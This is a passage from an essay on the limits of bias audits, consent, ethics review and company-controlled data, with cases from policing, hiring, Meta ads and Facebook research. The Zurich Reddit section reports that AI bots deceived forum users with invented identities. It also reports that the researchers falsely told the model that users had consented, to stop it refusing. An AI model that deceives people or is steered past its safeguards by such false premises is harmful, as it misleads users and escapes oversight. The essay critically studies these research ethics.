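Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, two years after the paper on arrests. According to The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020), the police chief cited the cost, and the police commission's inspector general had found the data too unreliable to tell whether the software worked. Chicago's inspector general found that the scores its police system gave individuals were unreliable, and the city then scrapped the system. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica, and the police technology company SoundThinking in effect bought it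 in 2023.

Outsiders could rarely repeat the Los Angeles analysis elsewhere. *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (The Markup, 2021) studied 38 law enforcement agencies, but only one provided more than a few days of data on when officers were in the predicted zones. Without such records, nobody can determine how the predictions affected arrests.

Predictive policing is still in use. The free-market R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (July 2026) finds the evidence mixed but sees promise in careful, transparent forecasts of where crime will happen. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes a US Border Patrol programme that targets drivers rather than places. It scans licence-plate records and flags cars whose routes look suspicious, so that officers can pull them over. In September 2026,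 Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a report by 404 Media that Border Patrol units also analyse people's financial activity and pass tips to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

An auditor could check whether the Border Patrol's software flags drivers of every race equally often. A driver pulled over for taking an unusual route could accept that it does and still ask why the route was grounds for a stop.

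### Hiring tools that pass

Bias audits of hiring software are a clearer case of a check that misses the main objection. Some of this software scores applicants on recorded video interviews or on simple games, such as one in which they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Narayanan reports that bias audits have become standard in the industry and that vendors use them as a selling point. But he knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors test *validity*, meaning whether the scores predict job performance.

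A useless hiring tool can easily pass a bias audit. Suppose that each of two groups has 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 would do the job well, and that the tool picks 200 from each group at random. It selects 20% of the applicants and about 20% of the good workers in both groups, so its selection rates show no bias. But only about 60 of the 200 chosen from each group would do the job well, the same 30% as among all the applicants.

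Few outsiders have managed to test the real products. When journalists tested Retorio, which analyses videos, the same video scored much higher after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. One product's failure doesn't prove that the others fail, but employers and applicants have no good reason to assume that an untested tool works.

American discrimination law may encourage this neglect, because an employer whose tool selects every group at the same rate may never have to show that the tool relates to the job. Narayanan suggests that employers keep buying such tools because they save money and help in court, and perhaps because traditional interviews don't work very well either.

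Narayanan also thinks that performing for a machine demeans applicants, and that the burden falls mostly on people seeking jobs in shops and call centres. The programmers who build these tools rarely have to go through them. An audit of one tool cannot detect this inequality, because it compares only people the tool has assessed.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Sometimes the disparity is the main problem. Investigators and academics found that Facebook could show an advertisement mostly to people of one race or sex even when the advertiser had not asked it to. When the advertisement is for a flat, some people never learn that the flat is available. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to correct how it delivers housing advertisements.

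The settlement uses a measure called *variance*. Let $E_g$ be group $g$'s share of all the advertisements recently shown to the users an advertiser could reach, and let $D_g$ be its share of the times Meta showed this particular one. Then

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |E_g - D_g|.$$

Suppose an advertisement is expected to go 42% to Black users and 58% to white users, but instead goes 62% to Black users and 38% to white users. Each share is off by 20 percentage points, and the variance is half the sum of these gaps, or 20%. Meta's system measures the variance and adjusts its bids for each user's attention to reduce it. Meta must keep the variance by estimated race at or below 10% for 81% of housing advertisements shown at least 1,000 times.

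Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, half to study race and half to study sex, and labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing to switch the correction on. In all 18 tests on race, variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. In 15 of the 18 tests on sex, variance was already below 5% without the correction, so there was less to correct.

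Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's expected shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the corrected advertisements. This method almost guarantees that the corrected advertisements look closer to the target than the uncorrected ones. But the change in who saw an advertisement does not depend on that estimate. For one hair product, the audience was 60% to 65% Black without the correction and 43% to 44% Black with it.

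A bias check found a real wrong, and a legal settlement led to a correction that outsiders could confirm. The correction also reduced the number of people who saw each advertisement by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair product, both groups being compared saw the advertisement less. Equality reached this way, by showing advertisements to fewer people, is worth less to someone looking for a home. When Imana and colleagues instead split an advertiser's budget equally among four groups defined by race and sex, they usually reached more people in every group, so the losses were avoidable.

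The settlement's measure also has gaps. It counts how often Meta shows an advertisement, not how many people see it, so advertising a flat once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. Meta could also leave the largest campaigns uncorrected and still meet its targets, although Imana and colleagues do not show that it does. When they labelled the hair product as a job or credit advertisement, categories that Meta corrects voluntarily, variance stayed above 10%, which suggests that the legal requirement mattered.

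### Three complaints about a check

People who say that a bias check proves nothing may mean any of three things.

| Complaint | Example | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The check was done badly, so it could have missed the disparity it was looking for | The Los Angeles trial had few arrests inside the boxes | More data or better measurement |
| It measured the wrong comparison | The trial compared an algorithm with analysts whose maps may also have been unfair; Meta's measure counts views instead of people | A different bias check |
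| It answered a different question | Hiring audits compare groups but do not test whether the scores predict good work | Evidence or argument about something other than disparity |

Confusing these leads to bad remedies. If the LAPD had run its trial for ten years, it could have measured the racial mix of arrests inside the boxes very precisely, but it would still have been comparing the algorithm with the analysts. Researchers could improve the comparison by surveying residents about crimes they had suffered, including unreported ones, and checking whether patrols went where those crimes happened. They still would not know whether residents wanted more patrols or preferred street lights.

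The argument at UCLA shows how easily the two sides can address different questions. The student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (2019), reported that in April 2019, 68 students and faculty members objected that Brantingham's research naturalised policies that fall unequally on Black and brown communities. The mathematician Andrea Bertozzi, who had worked on the original experiment and invested in PredPol, defended the research in the same newspaper by pointing to peer review and to a study that had found lower crime. This defence did not answer the objection, because a policy can reduce crime and still distribute its burdens unfairly.

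The evidence on crime was also weaker than that defence implied. Brantingham and colleagues report that, at average patrol levels, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but they say the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

Critics can make the opposite mistake of treating a weak bias check as support for a broader objection. The trial's low statistical power is not evidence that sending police to deal with problems caused by poverty is wrong. Critics who hold that view have to argue for it directly and answer Brantingham and colleagues' question of whether police who ignored an accurate forecast would be negligent. By contrast, better checks can settle most of the dispute over Meta's housing advertisements, because people mainly objected to who saw the ads.

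### Do bias checks delay reform?

Los Angeles dropped PredPol even though PredPol's founders had reported no racial difference in arrests. This is a small piece of evidence that passing a bias check does not protect a system from being dropped. The decision was not a clear victory for reform, however, because the department's next effort shared many of the old flaws, as Bhuiyan (2021) reported in *LAPD Ended Predictive Policing Programs amid Public Outcry*.

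To test the effect on opinion, researchers could describe the same hiring tool to several groups of legislators or voters, telling some that it had passed a bias audit, some that it had failed, and others nothing about an audit. They could then ask everyone whether the law should require proof that the tool predicts good work. If support were lowest among those told that the tool had passed, audits would probably be weakening demand for wider reform. If hearing about either result raised support, audits might help by drawing attention to the tool.

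To find out what institutions do, researchers could compare tools just above and just below a pass mark. Under the American 80% guideline, a tool passes if it selects one group at 81% of another's rate and fails at 79%, though two such tools may be almost identical. If buyers of the narrowly passing tools were later less likely to test validity or create an appeals process, that would be good evidence that passing delays these steps. The comparison would not work if vendors adjusted their tools to score just above the mark, but researchers could detect this from a suspicious cluster of results at 80% or 81%.

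Britain may soon provide a real case. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for mandatory independent testing of police systems, a ban on discriminatory ones, a right to challenge decisions and a strong regulator. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* announced an independent watchdog for current and future police technologies. If the watchdog requires bias tests, researchers could follow what ministers and police forces do after a system passes. They could count how often officials cite the result when they refuse a right of appeal, and how often campaigners use published tests to win one.

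## What consent, privacy rules and ethics review protect

Consent and privacy rules mainly protect the people whose data is collected. They apply at the time of collection, whereas a right of appeal helps people after a system has judged them. In the study of missed hearings, every defendant signed a consent form and the researchers used anonymised records. Next year's defendants will not have signed one, but if the court adopts the team's recommendation, it will supervise some of them more closely because of a pattern in other people's records.

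### Five hundred volunteers

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, call this problem the "tyranny of the minority". Their example is the American retailer Target, which knew that customers on its baby shower registry were probably pregnant. Its analysts worked out what these women tended to buy and looked for the same purchases in other customers' records. Target might therefore guess that a woman was pregnant even if she had not joined the registry.

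Suppose 500 of a town's 10,000 residents agree to tell researchers whether they are behind on their rent. The researchers find that people in arrears shop differently, and they train a model to predict arrears from supermarket loyalty-card records, which cover the whole town. The other 9,500 residents never agreed to take part. If the model labels 80% of them correctly, it is right about 7,600 people and wrong about 1,900. A landlord who obtained the predictions could turn away people from both groups.

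How much the model reveals depends on how common arrears are. If one resident in five is behind, guessing that everybody is up to date would be correct for 80% of them. If half are behind, the same guess would be correct for only 4,750 of the 9,500 residents, and the model adds 2,850 correct labels.

Refusing to take part does little to protect the person who refuses. If 100 of the volunteers withdrew and the model's accuracy fell to 79%, it would still label 7,584 of the remaining 9,600 people correctly, probably including most of those who had withdrawn.

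Barocas and Nissenbaum think a consent form simple enough to follow leaves out details that matter. A form also can't list uses that nobody has thought of yet. Even a perfect form would protect only the people asked to sign it.

Anonymity has a similar limit. A company can replace a customer's name with a random number and still recognise the same customer next time and decide which offers to show them. The landlord needs to know only how the 500 volunteers' shopping differed, not who they were.

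Learning about some people from the data of others can't always be wrong, because medicine depends on it. Researchers who followed volunteers helped establish that smoking causes lung cancer, and they didn't need every smoker's permission. Much depends on how such knowledge is used, since a doctor can use it to warn a patient and an insurer can use it to raise the patient's premium. This fits the conclusion of Barocas and Nissenbaum, who see a role for consent and anonymity but point out that a patient signs a consent form only after experts have judged that the study is worth its risks. Consent has often been the only safeguard online.

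### Adam's tattoo and Ben's arrest

Someone then has to judge the uses, and the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen thinks this should be a collective decision. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), she distinguishes two relations that data create. The *vertical* relation is between a person and whoever collects their data, and the *horizontal* relation is between that person and everyone who shares some relevant feature with them. Consent and most privacy rights deal with the vertical relation.

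In Viljoen's example, the authorities photograph a prisoner called Adam, and a company uses the picture of his tattoo to train software that recognises gang tattoos. A police officer then uses the software to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. If Adam had a right to refuse, he would probably use it, and Ben would be safer.

Viljoen then changes the story so that Adam has left the gang and regrets joining it. He posts pictures of his tattoos on a website for enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. The company buys the website and trains its software on the pictures. Adam has agreed to share them and approves of the result, but an officer can still detain Ben.

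Either relation can be unequal. In the first story, Adam was in prison and could hardly refuse. A stronger right to refuse, or payment for his data, might improve his position. In LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, Viljoen argues that even "gold standard consent" and a wage would not settle what happens to other people the company classifies the same way.

A company that trains prediction models wants Adam's data largely because it can use the data to learn about people like Ben. Viljoen therefore doesn't regard the effect on others as an accidental by-product like smoke, which a factory would gladly get rid of if it could do so for free.

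Viljoen also cites Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the Facebook profiles of about 87 million people through an app that 270,000 people had installed. Most of the 87 million were friends of those users, and the company took their data without asking them. A stricter consent rule could have prevented that. A second problem is that the company used the profiles to train a program for targeting political advertisements, which could also reach people whose profiles the company had never seen.

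Viljoen wants more democratic institutions to decide how organisations collect and use data. This would give Ben a say, but perhaps not a useful one, because few voters have gang tattoos and a majority might approve the software. Ben would still need an individual right to find out why the officer stopped him and to challenge the reason.

### Who counts as a human subject

The American rules for ethics review partly exclude people like Ben. Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford examined those rules in a 2016 article, *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* The main regulation, the Common Rule, was designed around researchers who intervene in people's lives, talk to them or obtain private information that identifies them. It largely leaves out research on public datasets, on the assumption that using information that is already public adds little risk.

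Metcalf and Crawford argue that combining public facts can do new harm. One of their examples is a study that tried to identify the anonymous street artist Banksy by comparing the locations of his artworks with addresses linked to a man whom a newspaper had already named. The facts were all public, but combining them made it harder for the man and his family to avoid attention.

Critics object to the way the rules separate research from everyday business practice. The Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society's *Perspectives on Big Data, Ethics, and Society* also describes a mismatch between the field's methods and the existing rules.

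The United States has since revised the Common Rule, but the rule still exempts much research on publicly available information. It also lets researchers ask for broad consent, in which people agree in advance to later studies that nobody has planned in detail. Review boards are still instructed not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among the study's risks, so a board that ignored Ben's arrest would be following its instructions. Even if a narrow remit is justified, someone other than the board then has to consider harms like Ben's arrest.

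Ethical approval doesn't always prevent distress to a group, even when researchers only read what people have posted. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes an ethically approved study of Reddit posts. The researchers retracted it after complaints from several sources, and the lead author, Minna Lyons, apologised for the distress it caused the community. Such approval seems to be unusual. A 2021 review found that only 13.9% of the Reddit studies it examined mentioned a term such as "institutional review board", although some of the others may have been reviewed without reporting it.

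### Facebook's experiment on emotions

The Facebook experiment on moods lasted one week in January 2012 and involved 689,003 people. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list. For some users, each positive post by a friend had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out when they opened their feed. Other users lost negative posts in the same way, and control groups lost posts at random.

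Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in every thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. Word counts are a rough measure of mood, since someone whose friends sound gloomy may just write less cheerfully out of tact. The paper argued that such small effects could still matter across so many users.

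"Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks" treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy, a condition of opening an account, as informed consent. Cornell University, where co-author Hancock worked and co-author Guillory had been a student, did not review the experiment as human-subjects research. Its review board decided that the project fell outside the university's human research protection programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

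After a public outcry, the journal published an *editorial expression of concern*, which warns readers about a paper without retracting it. The journal accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but said the company's data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

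The main problem with this experiment was that Facebook ran it without users' consent. If Facebook had asked people and included only those who agreed, most of the complaint would have disappeared. It would still have hidden posts by friends who had not agreed, but that seems a minor harm in a feed that already left out many posts. A consent form also would not have limited how Facebook used what it learned.

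### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. People post opinions for others to dispute, and anyone whose mind changes awards the commenter a "delta". The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI, and the researchers told neither its members nor its moderators what they were doing.

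Their draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes how they assigned each post at random to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, the models received only the post. In the personalised treatment, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the third treatment, the team used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the software generated 16 replies and selected one through a knockout tournament judged by a language model. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content before it was posted.

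Accounts of the experiment's size differ. The Washington Post's *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reports that the researchers said they had tried to launch 34 accounts. Within two weeks, 21 were shadow-banned, which hid their posts from other users, leaving 13. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals for comments and deltas. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed an archive of the comments that the moderators released with Reddit's permission.

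| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1,061 posts | Posts on which the researchers commented, according to their draft | *Can AI Change Your View?* |
| 478 observations | Those left after the researchers dropped posts that people later deleted | *Can AI Change Your View?* |
| 1,783 comments | All comments, which together earned 137 deltas | The Decoder |
| 1,532 comments | Comments in the archive, from 33 accounts on 1,515 threads | Jaidka and Ahmed |

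Some of the differences have plausible explanations, though the draft doesn't confirm them. The researchers say in the draft that the experiment was still going on, so they may have commented on more posts afterwards. They may also have left out comments from the banned accounts, which other users could not see. The archive includes 33 accounts, so it must cover some banned ones, but it may lack comments that someone had already removed.

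The researchers reported that 18% of personalised comments earned a delta, compared with 17% of generic ones, 9% of those from the specially trained model, and about 3% of comparable comments by people. The 95% confidence intervals for the personalised and generic treatments overlap almost completely (13% to 25% and 12% to 23%), so guessing users' ethnicity and politics made little or no detectable difference.

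The exclusions also matter, because the researchers dropped 55% of the posts. If the remaining 478 posts were split equally among the three treatments, the comments earned about 70 deltas. If none of the dropped posts produced a delta, the success rate across all 1,061 posts would be about 7%. The Decoder's totals give a similar rate of just under 8% (137 deltas for 1,783 comments). That is still more than twice the human rate, but a fair comparison would have to treat deleted posts the same way for people and machines.

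### Invented lives

The accounts posted AI-generated comments that claimed made-up personal experiences. The moderators' announcement, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In a blog post with the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes instructions that banned deception but told the model it could "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences".

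Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the archived comments claimed some identity. The count includes any first-person claim about a job, background or experience, so most of those comments were probably less disturbing than the moderators' examples. A language model labelled the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of its judgements about identity.

The model's invented life stories also weaken the experiment's main finding. Willison points out that people who are free to make up a convincing personal story might win more arguments than people who stick to the truth, whether or not a machine writes the words. A fairer test would have included a treatment in which the model was not allowed to claim a personal identity.

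The researchers also lied in their instructions to the model. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the instructions for guessing users' characteristics said the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so the model should not worry about ethics or privacy. The researchers presumably wanted to keep it from refusing. They evidently knew what consent would have involved, since they described it accurately in their false claim.

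### What the ethics committee could do

The draft says that the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the university described something weaker. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers did not follow the last recommendation. The university said that such recommendations are not legally binding and that the researchers were responsible for the project. If a committee cannot reject a study, its approval shows little more than that it reviewed the proposal.

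Reports also differ on the date of the review. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) says the committee was told of the study only in the month before the article appeared, but also that it advised the researchers before they began posting. Retraction Watch puts the review in April 2024, which is almost certainly right because the researchers gave the moderators an approval number beginning 24.04.

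The committee may not have reviewed the experiment as it was carried out. It considered a larger, four-study project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The moderators say that the researchers switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The researchers also mentioned a provision that let them apply for approval of a group of studies before settling the details of each.

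The team contacted the moderators in March 2025, after it had finished collecting data. It apologised for breaking the rules but said the subject was important enough to justify doing so. The moderators complained to the university, asked for an apology and asked it to prevent publication. They told the forum's members on 26 April.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. At first it defended publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important, but the researchers later decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and threatened legal demands.

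The moderators did not name the researchers, who had asked for anonymity. One team member told another Zurich scholar that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

Reddit later said it had improved its tools for detecting such accounts, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The university's committee promised stricter review and said it planned to coordinate with online communities before future experiments. It did not say it would have the power to reject a study, and a stricter recommendation would have made no difference to a team that was willing to ignore the first one.

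### Could the researchers have asked?

The researchers argued that people had to be unaware of the experiment, because the targets of a malicious bot would not know about it either. But people who post on r/ChangeMyView already know that others are trying to persuade them, since every direct reply must challenge some part of the post. They did not know that a machine had written the reply. With the moderators' agreement, the team could have recruited members who were willing to receive some AI-written replies over several months without being told which ones. Those members would have been more suspicious than usual, which might have lowered the success rate.

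A later experiment shows what researchers can learn with consent. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot the team had built. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. For eight weeks, the chatbot gave some of them arguments against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This shifted their views by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations.

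Getting consent had drawbacks. Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, and they accept that knowing about the study may have affected how people responded. They also studied a chatbot that people knew was a machine, so their experiment cannot replace one on bots that pose as people. But it shows that researchers can hide the topic and timing of persuasion without hiding the whole experiment. Researchers who want to hide more would have to show that what they could learn only that way was worth the deception.

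The Zurich researchers did not obtain consent, but obtaining it would not have removed every objection. The people who started the discussions could have agreed to hear from a bot, but they could not have consented for the Black people or rape survivors it impersonated, or for other members who read the forum. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people will still trust that they are talking to other people there, and whether the community can serve its purpose if they don't. The harm to trust is hard to measure, and some of it may have come from the news coverage. A researcher could compare how often members posted and awarded deltas before and after the announcement, and check whether similar forums changed over the same period.

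### Permission from a community

Researchers can ask a community for consent as well as its individual members. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says an ethics committee might waive individual consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth the exception. Researchers should then tell participants what happened and why as soon as possible, and let them withdraw their data.

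Hurst treats permission from a community's authority as a separate requirement. This requirement was first meant for rural communities, but researchers also ask a school's administration before they study its pupils. Hurst would have required the Zurich team to ask the moderators, who say they would have refused. The moderators also say they are happy to help researchers who ask first, and they distinguish between observing members and manipulating them.

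Researchers who ask a community for permission sometimes get it. J. Nathan Matias worked with the moderators of r/science, another Reddit forum, on an experiment that displayed the rules prominently in some discussions and not in others. In a 2019 paper, Matias reported that newcomers followed the rules more often when they saw them, so the community benefited from the research.

The Zurich experiment would have given r/ChangeMyView little benefit beyond a warning about bots. Moderators are volunteers whom members did not necessarily elect. They can reasonably decide whether an experiment may take place in their forum, but they have no obvious right to let researchers guess a particular member's ethnicity. Where possible, researchers should therefore get both the moderators' permission and each member's consent.

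### The CARE principles

Indigenous peoples have developed the idea of collective permission furthest. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance:

- *Collective benefit.* Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
- *Authority to control.* They have the right to govern data about their people, lands and resources.
- *Responsibility.* Those who work with the data must show how they are supporting Indigenous peoples' self-determination.
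- *Ethics.* Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should be the main concern at every stage, including later uses of the data.

They complement the FAIR principles, a widely used standard under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet all four while the people it describes have no say in who reuses it.

The case of the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon, shows why individual consent may not be enough. From 1990, members gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University, hoping to learn why so many of them had diabetes. The forms they signed referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. Some of this work suggested that the tribe's ancestors had come from Asia, which contradicted its traditional account of its origins.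 In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining samples.

Clearer consent forms would have helped people who wanted only diabetes research. But a finding about the tribe's origins concerns every member, and researchers might have reached it with blood from a few dozen willing people. Under the CARE principles, the tribe could have considered the research on its origins before it began. It might have refused, or agreed only if its members saw the results first.

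### Who should have a veto?

Collective permission could also let powerful groups block research on themselves. For example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) measured racial discrimination in hiring by answering about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs. Those with white-sounding names received about 50% more calls from employers than similar ones with Black-sounding names. Employers' associations might well have vetoed the study if they could have.

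In this experiment, as in Zurich's, the researchers invented people, deceived their subjects and did not ask for consent. But this experiment tested whether employers treated applicants lawfully, and each employer lost only a few minutes reading a CV. Employers who knew about the test could easily have changed their behaviour, so it would have been hard to get the same evidence openly. In Zurich's experiment, the person who replied to a false story about rape had no comparable power over anyone, and the researchers could have tested an AI's arguments without inventing the story.

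The CARE principles are based on Indigenous peoples' right to govern themselves, and on a history in which outsiders took data from them and gave little back. They do not give employers or police forces a veto. The danger comes from extending them to any group that calls itself a community. A company, for example, might claim to speak for its users. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), which condemned the Zurich experiment, warns that companies already cite unethical research and users' privacy when they restrict studies in the public interest.

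Even a legitimate authority can use a veto to protect itself. A tribal council or a church might refuse a study of violence against women that many women in the community want. An ethics committee could ask the women separately, and could allow the study to go ahead with volunteers if the leaders refused mainly to avoid criticism.

The moderators' distinction between observing and manipulating helps to limit a veto. Under it, a police force could refuse an experiment inside its stations but not an analysis of its arrest records. The hiring experiment would need an exception, which the employers' power and the lack of an open alternative could justify. Observation can also do harm, as the retracted Reddit study showed. Researchers shouldn't need landlords' permission to read a public forum where they swap tips on screening tenants, but they should ask before studying a forum where abuse survivors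 support one another.

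## Whether research can be independent when a company controls the data

Meta can withhold data on which posts it showed to which users, so a team that wants to test how Facebook affects politics needs the company's cooperation or a way around it. If the company cooperates, the researchers depend on the organisation they are studying, even if every user has consented.

The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study is a good case for judging how much a company's control of the data matters, because its researchers took unusual care. In the spring of 2020, 17 academics and a team of Meta employees began planning experiments on consenting users during the presidential campaign. An outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, watched them work for three years.

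### The terms of the partnership

According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram Impact Democratic Processes*, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker were recommended to Meta by the two academics who had founded Social Science One, which builds partnerships between companies and researchers. Stroud and Tucker then chose the other 15 academics, mostly from the same network. Meta could not veto their choices, though Wagner says one could argue that it had already vetted people in that network.

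| Matter | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Research costs | Meta paid them, but the academics and their universities took no money |
| Changes to people's feeds | Both teams designed them, and Meta could refuse |
| Surveys | NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran them |
| Raw platform data | Meta held them; the academics checked code, watched analyses on shared screens and reran some of them on data without identities |
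| Analysis and wording | The lead academic authors had the final say |
| Publication | Meta could ask for changes to protect confidential or personal information, but could not block a result |

The exception for confidential information limited what academics could report in a study of political advertising. They had planned to report how many minutes a day people spent on Facebook and Instagram, but Meta regarded this as sensitive business information and released only figures relative to the average.

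The participants had agreed to take part, unlike the people in Facebook's 2012 experiment on emotions. They saw an invitation at the top of their feed, read a form describing how the feed might change, and earned at least $30 for completing the surveys. NORC's review board approved the experiments. The team also *preregistered* its work, filing its hypotheses and methods before seeing the results. It would have stopped any experiment that reduced participants' intention to vote by significantly more than five percentage points. It also calculated that its experiments could shift at most 49 votes in the largest state, even if they worked as well as a campaign's persuasion efforts.

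### Three experiments on the feed

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of Facebook's ranking algorithm on about 23,000 users and a parallel experiment on Instagram. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual algorithm.

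People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that on Facebook the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, and their exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. But their *affective polarization*, the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one, did not change significantly, and neither did their knowledge of the election or their turnout.

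Another experiment removed every reshared post from some users' Facebook feeds. These users saw less political news and knew less about recent events, but the researchers detected no change in polarization. A third team cut by about a third the content people saw from sources that shared their politics, and detected no effect on eight preregistered measures of attitudes.

These are strong designs because random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed in some other important way. But only 1.3% of people who saw the invitation agreed to take part. In the experiment on resharing, participants whose feeds did not change spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American user. The researchers weighted the results to represent all users, which corrects for differences they measured but may miss others.

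The experiments also changed too few people's feeds to change the platform as a whole. A participant with a chronological feed still saw posts that friends had found through the algorithm, and newspapers and politicians still had reason to write posts that the algorithm would promote. If Facebook polarizes people by rewarding angry politicians, changing some voters' feeds for three months might not reveal it.

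### Meta's account and the academics' response

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave the company's public account of the results in July 2023 in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media and Democracy*. He said the results added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". He also said the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence".

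The word "alone" makes the first claim easy to defend, because a critic who thinks that Facebook worsens existing divisions could accept it. Hendrix and Barrett (2024), in *The Politics of Social Media Research*, call it a straw man for this reason. Clegg went further, however, and said there was also little evidence of meaningful effects on important political attitudes and behaviour. The experiments support this for a short change to one feature, but they do not cover the effects of having Facebook in a country for 20 years.

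Meta wanted to release the statement before the papers but held it back after Stroud and Tucker objected strongly. The academics had their own publicity team and refused to meet Meta's. In their announcement, in UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms in 2020 Election* (2023), they emphasised that algorithms have a "tremendous impact" on what people see. The journal *Science* also disputed Clegg's interpretation, and Wagner thought it was right to do so.

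The same disagreement followed the next experiment, in which participants deactivated their accounts before the election. Meta again said the results showed little impact. The economist Matthew Gentzkow, who co-led the experiment, replied that the team was not ruling out other ways Facebook and Instagram might contribute to polarization over time.

### Independence by permission

Wagner had access to the project's emails and drafts, attended hundreds of meetings and interviewed people on both sides. In *Science*, he called the studies rigorous, transparent and ethical, but said they were not a model for future collaborations because the academics had "independence by permission". He explained this judgement to Justin Hendrix in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023) and described several ways Meta had shaped the work.

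Meta let the academics switch off the algorithm or hide reshared posts, but it refused when some of them proposed designing new features that might reduce polarization. They could therefore test only whether removing parts of Facebook helped, not whether new features would improve it. A company might refuse because new features are expensive to build, but it would also be awkward for Meta if outsiders found an improvement it did not want to adopt.

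The academics also had to know what to ask for. One team wanted data on who followed whom but understood that it could not have them. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have had some network data. This may have been a misunderstanding, but former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer anything else.

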